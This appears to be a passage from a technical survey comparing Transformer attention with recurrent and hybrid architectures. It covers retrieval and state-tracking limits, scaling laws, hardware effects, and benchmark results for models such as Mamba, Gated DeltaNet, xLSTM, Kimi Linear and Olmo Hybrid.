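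The gap also appeared in language models that had never been trained to copy. Jelassi and colleagues gave Transformers and Mamba models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters a list of names and telephone numbers and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Transformer beat the largest Mamba, even though the Mamba models predicted ordinary text slightly better.

The storage bound can't be the whole reason, because the larger Mamba models had enough bits to hold the text. Modern recurrent states can be very large. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model in which each recurrent layer keeps about 553,000 numbers. At 16 bits each, those numbers could hold more than 500,000 random tokens by the calculation above. A full-attention layer would need 485 times as much memory for a text of 32,000 tokens. In practice, the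 difficulty seems to be learning to store information in the state and retrieve it, which the bound doesn't address.

### Retrieval, and what one attention layer adds

Few tasks require copying a whole text exactly. In *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) prove that the limit also applies to questions with a one-token answer, such as which token stood at position i or which token followed a given name. If a recurrent network's memory grows more slowly than the text, it must fail on long enough texts, whereas a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and parameters can succeed.

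The proof uses two imaginary people, Anna and Ben. Anna runs the network over the text and sends Ben only the network's final state. Ben can then ask the network about any position in the text. If the network always answered correctly, the state would have to contain the whole text, which is too big to fit. Having the network write out its reasoning doesn't help, because it would write every step from the same incomplete state.

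How much a model must store depends heavily on whether it sees the question before the text. When Jelassi and colleagues put the question first, Mamba and the LSTM generalised perfectly to longer inputs, since they could store the question and ignore everything that didn't match. The same applies to an agent that knows in advance what it will need. A robot told to remember which drawer holds the scissors needs only a few bits of state, while one that may be asked anything about its morning needs something closer to a full record.

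Wen, Dang and Lyu prove that adding a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network removes its retrieval limit. If this hybrid can write out intermediate steps, it can carry out any computation that takes polynomial time. They also compared a Transformer with a Mamba model and a hybrid, both trained to imitate it, on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They kept only questions that all three models answered correctly when given just the two relevant paragraphs. Then they mixed in up to six irrelevant paragraphs in random order. Mamba's accuracy fell most as the number of irrelevant paragraphs grew, and the hybrid did much better with only four attention layers. When the relevant paragraphs always came last, the accuracy of all three models held steady, so the length of the text didn't cause the drop.

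Recurrent layers in such hybrids save memory, and they can also determine what attention looks up. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave released hybrid language models a dictionary of eight entries and asked for one. In a model with nine billion parameters, they copied the output of one block of recurrent layers from a prompt about one entry into a prompt about another. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 97 to 99 per cent of cases.

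### Learning from the prompt

A language model can pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its parameters, an ability called in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces much of this ability to pairs of attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Anna Smith" and later "Anna" again. The head in the earlier layer has already added to the vector for "Smith" the information that it came after "Anna". When "Anna" reappears, the head in the later layer, called an induction head, uses that information to find "Smith" and make it more likely as the next word. This works even for names the model has never seen. It needs two layers because the second head uses the first one's output.

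Olsson and colleagues followed 34 Transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared in a short period early in training, just as the induction heads formed. Disabling these heads in small models removed much of the ability. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and they call the overall case circumstantial.

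Later work has strengthened the case that induction heads matter in medium-sized models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on invented token sequences when their induction heads were disabled. A model with three billion parameters became much less accurate but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. But induction heads are especially well suited to such sequences, and other heads may matter more on other tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from "function vector" heads, which carry a summary of the task. Induction heads may also be slow to form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that,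 in a simplified setting, the training time needed grows with the square of the context length.

An agent could use the same mechanism to recall what happened the last time it was in a similar situation, if that experience is still in its context.

Wen, Lin and colleagues cite the idea that attention favours functions of only a few inputs. It comes from *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021). For attention layers whose parameters stay below a fixed size, the paper proves that the number of training examples needed to learn such functions grows only with the logarithm of the context length. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million only doubles that logarithm. This helps explain how a Transformer can cope with a long context in which most tokens are irrelevant, but it explains little about problems where every token matters.

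### Keeping track of a changing state

In the shell game, a performer hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups many times, and an observer must say where the ball ended up. Every swap can change the answer. A recurrent network can keep the current arrangement in its state and apply each swap as it arrives. An attention layer has to combine all the swaps at once by taking a weighted average, which is a poor way to combine steps whose order matters. If each layer applied one swap, the number of layers would have to grow with the number of swaps.

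A network could work faster by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and about 20 for a million. But the depth required still grows with the number of swaps, while a Transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Complexity theory makes this precise with two classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve at any input length, using a polynomial number of gates, some of which take majority votes. In NC¹, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Merrill and colleagues recount that a fixed-depth Transformer can compute only what lies in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Tracking swaps of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most theorists believe but nobody has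 proved, no such Transformer can track these swaps at every input length.

S4 and Mamba are recurrent, but they also lie within TC⁰ because their state updates are too simple. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid, can track swaps only if its update matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which let it exchange two stored values rather than only blend them.

Merrill and colleagues trained small models to test the theory. When the task was to track swaps, the Transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, while Gated DeltaNet stayed near-perfect. Without negative eigenvalues, Gated DeltaNet scored 21 per cent on 64 swaps, about the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five answers. On a pure lookup task the Transformer was near-perfect, while Gated DeltaNet scored 68 per cent with 128 stored bits, where guessing gives 50. The third task was to track swapped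 pointers and then look up the bit that one of them pointed to. Only the hybrid model stayed near-perfect. Merrill and colleagues prove that no pure recurrent network can solve this task at every length, and that no pure Transformer can either if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.

### Writing the steps down

A Transformer can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps. If it writes the order of the cups after each swap, each step needs only the latest order and the next swap. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this as turning a deep internal representation into output tokens that the model can then read as input. Wen, Dang and Lyu recount earlier proofs that, with enough written steps, a Transformer can carry out any polynomial-time computation.

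Writing the steps one after another takes time. The delay is often acceptable for a language model, but it may not be for a controller that sends motor commands many times a second. The model also has to learn to write such steps. According to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), a pretrained Transformer with 0.6 billion parameters learned to follow programs that shuffled variables only when the training examples often showed the variables' values.

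Sometimes the environment stores information that a program would otherwise have to track. For example, a chess program must track the position if its input is only the moves, but not if it is given the current board.

### Acting without seeing everything

Lu and colleagues apply these limits to acting under partial observability. They start from regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. A standard example is PARITY, the set of strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. For any regular language, they construct a game in which the agent sees one symbol per step, accepts or rejects the string at the end, and earns a reward if it is right. An agent that could solve every partially observable problem would have to win all these games.

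Lu and colleagues first prove that, if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, any Transformer with fixed depth and at most polynomial width fails on the hardest regular languages at some episode length. Their second theorem doesn't need that assumption. It builds on a lemma by Michael Hahn, which shows that changing one early input among n changes a Transformer's final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But in PARITY, flipping any single symbol reverses the right answer. If the part of the agent that turns this vector into an action responds smoothly, the agent will be unable to tell an even string from an odd one once the strings are long enough. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value, because that choice doesn't respond smoothly to the vector. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have constructed a Transformer that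 handles PARITY in a comparable way.

Lu and colleagues prove that, for some POMDPs, Transformers fail at some sequence length. Their conclusion that Transformers cannot solve POMDPs even with massive data is too strong, since they also say that Transformers excel at tasks that only require recalling a few past observations. Tasks such as working out one's position in a maze are harder, but the paper reports finding no existing benchmark with discrete states in the hardest class.

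In their tests on simulated robots with hidden sensor readings, a linear recurrent network did better than a Transformer, with an average score of 88 against 39. The theorems don't explain that gap well. In half of the tasks the robot saw positions but not velocities, and it could estimate a velocity by subtracting one recent position from the next. Attention should suit that calculation, because it depends on only a few inputs.

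### From proofs to trained networks

An impossibility theorem of this kind guarantees failure at some length but doesn't specify the length. A few dozen layers should in principle be enough to handle millions of swaps by combining them in pairs. Trained Transformers fail at far fewer swaps, so their failures must have another cause, probably that training doesn't find this method.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) offers the most detailed comparison. It divides the task of tracking a program's variables into four levels of difficulty. The researchers trained models of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, then tested them on sequences of up to 64,000 assignments. They also tested the commercial models Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

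| Kind of assignment | Example | Trained Transformers | Trained Gated DeltaNet | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | x = 4, never changed | Accuracy falls at longer lengths | Perfect at all lengths | Strong |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | Accuracy falls at longer lengths | Perfect at all lengths | Strong |
| Update from own value | x = x + 5 | Accuracy falls at longer lengths | Perfect at all lengths | At chance on long inputs |
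| Swap | x and y trade values | Imperfect even at training lengths | Perfect at training lengths only | At chance on long inputs |

For the commercial models, "long" means between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar result for Transformers. A full-attention Transformer learned to track remainders at the training length but not beyond it, while a recurrent network with a more flexible update tracked them over sequences of 1,000 steps.

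A network may also fail to learn a solution that it can represent. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can in theory track any number of swaps, but in the StateBench tests (the benchmark behind the table) its accuracy dropped on sequences about ten times as long as those in training. Two seven-billion-parameter language models, a Transformer and the hybrid from *Olmo Hybrid*, scored at chance on swaps. Ordinary pretraining had evidently not taught the hybrid to track swaps, although its architecture allows it.

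Small assumptions can also change a proof's conclusion. According to an earlier theorem, Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues can't recognise strings of even length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes a version that can, by using rounding errors, which the earlier proof assumed didn't occur.

How much this matters depends on how often real tasks need such tracking. StateBench counted the steps in a set of Python functions at which changing a variable's value could alter the final result. Many functions had very few such steps, and many others had a lot. The same count on recordings of robots and games would show how often a controller has to track something it can't see.

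## How performance grows with scale, and what hardware rewards

Proofs about lookup and tracking concern particular tasks, but a developer planning a large model also needs to know how much a larger training budget will reduce its average prediction error. Since 2020, researchers have estimated this with scaling laws, which they first measured in detail on Transformers. If no other architecture followed such laws, that alone would be a strong reason to prefer Transformers.

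### What ten times the computation buys

The usual measure of a language model's error is its loss, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 10 per cent has a loss of 2.30. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 10, as if the model were guessing among ten equally likely tokens.

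Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell as a power of the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the amount of training computation C, provided the other factors weren't holding the model back:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076  L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095  L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

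The constants N_c, D_c and C_c depend on the text and on how it is split into tokens. In a power law, every doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies it by 2^−0.076, or 0.949, a fall of about 5 per cent.

Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, a fall of 11 per cent. The table applies this with Kaplan and colleagues' constant, C_c = 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days. (A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, nearly four times what the big translation Transformer of 2017 needed.)

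| Training computation (petaflop-days) | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14.3 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10.7 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 | 15.2% |

The returns are small and they keep shrinking. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the computation, about a million times as much.

The line can't stay straight forever, because no model can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, therefore includes the floor L∞, so only the part of the loss above it follows a power law. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data, but they calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten. They also said they had no solid theory of why the laws hold.

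### How to spend the budget

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget must choose between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into the model, so that ten times the computation would allow five times the parameters and twice the data.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the computation calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the same computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher and several other larger models on a wide range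 of tasks.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the earlier advice was wrong because Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from the early part of training, which favoured large models trained for few steps. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), which compares Transformers with a modernised LSTM, describes a replication in which tuning mattered too. The replication examined the exponent linking the best model size to the computing budget, which Kaplan and colleagues had put at 0.73 and which would be 0.5 if model size and training data grew equally. The replicators got 0.571 when they matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. To reach Hoffmann and colleagues' figure, they also had to tune other training settings separately for each model size. A scaling law therefore describes a training recipe as well as an architecture, which matters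 when comparing two architectures with one recipe.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss with the formula L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, where E is a floor, N is model size and D is the amount of data. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports these exponents. They are larger than Kaplan's because they describe only the part of the loss above the floor. Making the model and the data each 3.2 times as large shrinks the model-size term by 32 per cent and the data term by 28 per cent.

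The resulting rule of thumb, 20 training tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation. It doesn't count the computation needed to run the model after training, which is lower for a smaller model. Developers now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* compares two models that would each process 200 billion tokens in use. One with 5.4 billion parameters trained on 367 billion tokens matches the loss of one with 7 billion trained on 276 billion, and needs 2.6 per cent less computation for training and use combined.

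Pretraining is still improving. In November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a common measure for AI developers. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets the figures as evidence that pretraining is not plateauing. But the figures plot loss against date, so they can't show how much of the recent improvement came from extra computation and how much from better data or methods.

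Loss also captures less of a model's ability than it did in 2020. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss forecasts a model's strength after pretraining but does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows. Ivanov estimates how much loss misses in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, scores on a general capabilities index rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier. An architecture with lower loss could therefore still be less capable after the later training.

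### Other architectures on the same kind of curve

Scaling laws are not unique to Transformers. Kaplan and colleagues note that EfficientNets, a family of convolutional image networks, also roughly follow a power law between size and accuracy. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports the same set of laws across several deep architectures and datasets, with exponents that depend on details such as the training algorithm. Architectures should therefore be compared by which curve is lower and which falls faster.

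Kaplan and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs trained on the same text with the same context of 1,024 tokens. With equal numbers of parameters, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as Transformers did, but they predicted later tokens less accurately. This fits the limits of an LSTM's fixed-size state. The gap is in prediction accuracy, so it doesn't depend on the speed of the chip.

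Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google ran a broader test in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022). They pretrained about 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same English web text for the same number of steps, then trained them further on language-understanding tasks. For each architecture, they fitted a straight line to performance against computation. The table gives the slopes for six of the architectures. A higher slope means the architecture gains more from extra computation.

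| Architecture | Main difference from the Transformer | Slope in pretraining | Slope on the later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Evolved Transformer | Layer found by automated search, with some convolution | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Lightweight convolution | Convolution in place of attention | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| MLP-Mixer | Simple learned mixing of tokens in the encoder | 0.32 | −0.03 |
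| Performer | Cheaper approximation to attention | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Switch Transformer | Only part of the network active for each token | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The plain Transformer had the steepest slope in both columns, though it wasn't always the best model at a given size. The Evolved Transformer did well on the later tasks at small sizes but fell behind at larger ones. Performer's pretraining score improved by only 2.7 per cent between its base and large sizes, against 8.4 per cent for the Transformer, and its score on a question-answering test fell from 37.8 to 30.8. Someone who tested these designs only at one small size could have picked one that did worse at larger sizes.

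The study is less conclusive than its range of sizes suggests. Tay and colleagues used a single recipe closely based on the one for T5, an earlier Google Transformer, which may have suited the Transformer best. They acknowledge scaling up the largest Switch Transformer badly. They included no network that is recurrent over the text, so the result doesn't apply to LSTMs or state space models.

Beck and colleagues made that comparison in 2025. Their xLSTM is a recurrent network whose memory updates can run in parallel during training, unlike those of the original LSTM. They trained 380 xLSTM models and 292 Transformers, from 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and counted attention's operations exactly instead of using the 6 × N × D shortcut. With the same number of operations, xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer throughout a range of almost five orders of magnitude.

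With more computation, the Transformer and xLSTM improved at nearly the same rate. At 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponent on computation was 0.050 for the Transformer, the same as Kaplan and colleagues' figure, and 0.047 for xLSTM. If these exponents are exact, the Transformer gains about 0.7 per cent on xLSTM with each tenfold increase in computation, and would need almost three such increases to close a gap of 2 per cent. The difference between the exponents is small enough that it may not hold outside the range tested.

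Beck and colleagues attribute xLSTM's lead to its using fewer operations to pass information between tokens, which allows a larger model for the same compute budget. When each model had the best size for its budget, xLSTMs and Transformers with the same number of parameters reached about the same loss. The lead grew with context length, as attention took up more of the Transformer's budget.

Three of the five researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, and the training recipe came from an earlier xLSTM model, so the Transformers may not have been trained as well as they could have been. The comparison also measures only loss, which might not show whether xLSTM shares Mamba's weakness at lookup. Still, the recurrent network improves almost as fast as the Transformer over this range, which is strong evidence against the idea that only attention scales.

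### The cost of waiting for the previous step

Operation counts don't measure how long the operations take. An LSTM must process a text of n tokens in n sequential steps. A Transformer layer does more arithmetic, but it processes all the tokens at once in a few large matrix multiplications. Starting each step takes a processor a little time, so when the steps are tiny, it spends most of its time waiting.

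Suppose a processor carries out 10¹⁴ operations a second and needs 5 microseconds to start each step (both figures are invented for illustration). It trains one layer on texts of n = 1,024 tokens, with vectors of d = 1,024 numbers. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, a Transformer layer, including its feed-forward part, takes 24d² + 2dn operations per token. An LSTM layer takes about 16d².

| | LSTM layer | Transformer layer |
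|---|---|---|
| Operations for one text | 17 billion | 28 billion |
| Steps that must happen in order | 1,024 | 6 |
| Time for one text | 5.3 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Time for 64 texts side by side | 16.1 ms | 17.9 ms |

With one text, the Transformer layer is about 17 times as fast as the LSTM, although it does more work, because the LSTM leaves the processor idle 97 per cent of the time. With 64 texts, the LSTM catches up because each of its steps handles 64 tokens. This helps explain why the speed gap between RNMT+ and the Transformer was modest, because translation systems process many short sentences together.

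The gap returns when a developer adds processors to finish sooner. If each of 64 processors handles one of the 64 texts, the Transformer layer finishes in 0.3 milliseconds. The LSTM still needs 5.3 milliseconds, and adding more processors can't bring it much below that. A developer could put more texts in each batch, but Kaplan and colleagues found that beyond a certain batch size, extra texts contribute less and less to learning.

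The argument applies to the LSTM but not to Mamba or xLSTM, whose updates a processor can compute in parallel.

When a model writes text or chooses actions one at a time, the Transformer loses the advantage of parallel computation, because in any architecture each new token depends on the previous one. Attention must also read its stored keys and values at every step. On a single GPU, after a prompt of 16,000 tokens, Beck and colleagues' largest xLSTM took less time per new token than their smallest Transformer. Controlling a robot from one stream of observations is closer to this case than to training on thousands of texts at once.

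### The hardware lottery

The Transformer may have been lucky that the available chips suited it. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says that an idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. By 1989, researchers had deep convolutional networks and backpropagation, the method that carries error signals back through the layers. Yet the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. Hooker blames much of the delay on ordinary processors, which are slow at matrix multiplication because they pass data through a narrow channel to memory. GPUs, designed for video games and film graphics, happened to be good at it. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another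 team trained a network for the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

The example closest to the Transformer's rivals is the capsule network, an image model meant to handle rotated objects better than convolution does. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Hooker doesn't claim that it would have won on different hardware, and concedes that this is hard to know.

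The hardware lottery persists for economic reasons. According to Hooker, a new chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Chip designers therefore optimise for models that already have commercial uses, and researchers with unusual designs have to use hardware built for other models.

### The bitter lesson

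In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that make use of computation work best in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He argues that when researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, it helps for a while and then holds the program back. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep improving with more computation.

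In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep networks later relied on even less of it. In vision, Sutton's example is that networks that assume only convolution and a few invariances replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

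In *A Better Lesson*, a reply written a week after Sutton's essay, Brooks connects the essay with the view, popular among newcomers to the field, that applying massive computation to a learning network works better than designing a specialised structure. Sutton's essay is easy to read as a prediction of the rise of the Transformer, which assumes less about images than convolution does.

### How well the two explanations fit

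Sutton's bitter lesson explains the move from hand-built programs to learned ones, and Kaplan and colleagues' results support its emphasis on computation. At a given number of parameters, a Transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, so size mattered far more than shape. But the bitter lesson doesn't explain why attention should beat recurrence. An LSTM has no more human knowledge of grammar built into it than a Transformer, and xLSTM learns from data and improves with computation at almost the same rate. Weaker built-in assumptions don't guarantee better scaling either. MLP-Mixer assumes very little about language, and its scores on the later tasks hardly rose with size.

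The hardware lottery fits the LSTM's decline better. In translation, RNMT+ was slower than the Transformer but no worse in quality. Some of that slowness would remain on any chip, though, because each step depends on the previous one, so adding processors can't cut the time below a minimum. Hardware also doesn't explain why the LSTM predicts less well than the Transformer late in a context, since Kaplan and colleagues compared models with equal numbers of parameters.

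In tests by Tay and colleagues, Performer ran 4.4 training steps per second at the large size and MLP-Mixer 3.9, against 3.6 for the Transformer, but the performance of both improved much less with scale. Speed on current chips may have been necessary for the Transformer's success, but it was not enough for these two designs.

A more serious objection is that models and chips have shaped each other. The Transformer suited existing matrix-multiplication code from the start, and its commercial success gave chip designers a strong reason to make it run even faster. Training-speed benchmarks in 2026 therefore reflect years of investment in the Transformer as well as its design, and an architecture that trains half as fast might have matched it with the same engineering effort. Comparing models at equal parameter counts or equal numbers of operations avoids much of this problem, but ignores how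 long the models actually take to run. On those measures, the original LSTM still looks weaker than the Transformer, while xLSTM does not.

Developers have the strongest reason to use a standard Transformer when a model is very expensive to train. Tay and colleagues advise caution about using a design that drastically changes attention in an expensive training run, but they add that designs suited to small scale can work well for people who don't need billions of parameters. A controller for a single machine may well be small enough for this to apply, and its developers would then have little reason to choose a Transformer for how it scales.

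## Language: full attention against recurrent and hybrid rivals

The recurrent layers in the Transformer's newest rivals are closer to attention than to the LSTM. Removing the softmax step from the attention formula turns attention into a recurrent network. The resulting layer needs far less memory for long texts but is worse at exact lookup.

### Attention without the softmax

For token t, ordinary attention turns the scores q_t·k_i into weights with a softmax and averages the values v_i of all tokens up to t. Suppose a layer skips the softmax and the division by √d, and uses the raw scores as weights:

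o_t = Σ_i (q_t·k_i) v_i

Each score is a single number, so (q_t·k_i) v_i equals (v_i k_iᵀ) q_t. Here v_i k_iᵀ is the matrix that results from multiplying every entry of the value by every entry of the key. The query is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum:

o_t = (Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ) q_t = S_t q_t

The matrix S_t contains everything the layer needs from the past, and each new token adds one term to it:

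S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

This is linear attention, a recurrent network whose state is the matrix S. The regrouping fails with the softmax because the exponential of q·k doesn't split into one factor for the query and another for the key.

Both routes give the same answer in the earlier example with "Anna", "waved" and "she". The raw scores for "she" were 4, 0 and 2, so the output is 4 × (10, 0) + 0 × (0, 10) + 2 × (5, 5) = (50, 10). By the other route, the three tokens' contributions add up to a matrix with rows (25, 10) and (5, 20), and multiplying it by the query (2, 0) also gives (50, 10). Dividing by the total score of 6 gives about (8.3, 1.7), close to the softmax result of (8.6, 1.4).

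If keys and values have 64 numbers each, the matrix S has 4,096 numbers at any text length. Ordinary attention stores 128 numbers per token, so S takes less memory after the first 32 tokens. But a lookup in S returns a value unmixed with others only if its key is at right angles to all the other stored keys. At most 64 such keys can be at right angles to one another, so lookups in a long text return mixtures of values. The softmax in ordinary attention limits this mixing by exaggerating differences between scores. Scores of 10 and 5 become weights in the ratio 148 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

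### Fading and overwriting

Plain linear attention can only add to its state, so if a program sets x to 4 and later to 2, the state holds 6 under the key for x. Newer layers differ mainly in how they remove old content. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) presents three of these layers as versions of one recurrence, S_t = S_{t−1}A_t + v_tB_t, where A_t controls what happens to the old state and B_t controls how the new value v_t enters it.

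In Mamba-2, A_t is a single number γ_t between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from the current token. The layer multiplies the whole state by γ_t before adding the new value. Models like this are called "selective" state space models because the decay factor depends on the token. Earlier state space models such as S4 used the same decay rate for every input. The original Mamba of 2023, by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, gave each number in the state its own input-dependent rate.

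Gated DeltaNet combines this fading with a delta update, which erases what the state holds under the current key before writing the new value. The table shows how each rule updates a state that holds x = 4 under the key (1, 0) and y = 7 under the key (0, 1) when the program sets x to 2. The fading and erasing rates are illustrative.

| Layer | Update | x and y afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | S + vkᵀ | 6 and 7 |
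| Mamba-2, γ = 0.5 | γS + vkᵀ | 4 and 3.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet, γ = 1, β = 1 | γS(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ | 2 and 7 |

Only the delta update replaces x and leaves y unchanged. Gated KalmaNet, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested, goes further by basing what it erases on all the earlier keys.

Doubling the erasing term kkᵀ lets the layer swap two values. With the key k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix I − kkᵀ turns the state (4, 7) into (5.5, 5.5), which loses both values, while I − 2kkᵀ turns it into (7, 4). Merrill and colleagues used this version in Olmo Hybrid because it can track swaps, such as those in a shell game.

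### Where recurrence alone falls short

In early tests, Jelassi and colleagues found that Mamba predicted ordinary text well but was poor at copying and lookup. Merrill and colleagues cite work that attributes most of the gap in loss between linear recurrent networks and Transformers to differences in how well they recall earlier text. They also cite a finding that Transformers learn better from examples in a prompt, probably for the same reason, since a model can use the examples in a long prompt only if it can find the relevant one.

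Adding a few full-attention layers restores much of the recall that recurrent models lack. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) cites an analysis of 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, which covered six kinds of linear attention and five ratios of linear to full-attention layers. Hybrids with three to six linear layers for every full-attention layer matched the Transformer's recall. The linear layer that worked best by itself was not always the best one in a hybrid, so comparisons of pure recurrent models can mislead a developer who plans to build a hybrid.

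### Hybrids trained from scratch

In October 2025, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI published *Kimi Linear*, which compares three models trained with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens. One used full attention with compressed keys and values. The other two were hybrids, one with Gated DeltaNet and one with Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's refinement of Gated DeltaNet with finer-grained gates. Moonshot's released model has 48 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active for any one token, according to vLLM's *Kimi Linear 48B A3B Instruct*. The scores below come from *Kimi Linear*.

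| Model | MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions, 4,000-token context) | RULER (finding and combining facts, 128,000-token context) |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 47.2 | 81.3 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 47.9 | 80.5 |
| Hybrid with Kimi Delta Attention | 51.0 | 84.3 |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid was roughly level with full attention. It was 0.7 points ahead on one test and only 0.8 behind on the other, which used long texts, where full attention should have its greatest advantage. Moonshot's own layer won clearly, but Moonshot's engineers presumably understood that layer best.

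Merrill and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026 with about 6 trillion tokens. They built Olmo Hybrid, which has 7.0 billion parameters, by replacing three-quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a 6.8-billion-parameter Transformer, with Gated DeltaNet. The hybrid needed 35 per cent fewer tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same loss on web text, and 49 per cent fewer to reach the same accuracy on MMLU, an older and easier set of exam questions. The table gives scores at the end of pretraining and after "mid-training", a shorter stage on more carefully chosen data.

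| Test | Olmo 3, pretrained | Olmo Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Olmo Hybrid, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science and technology, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| LBPP (coding problems) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |

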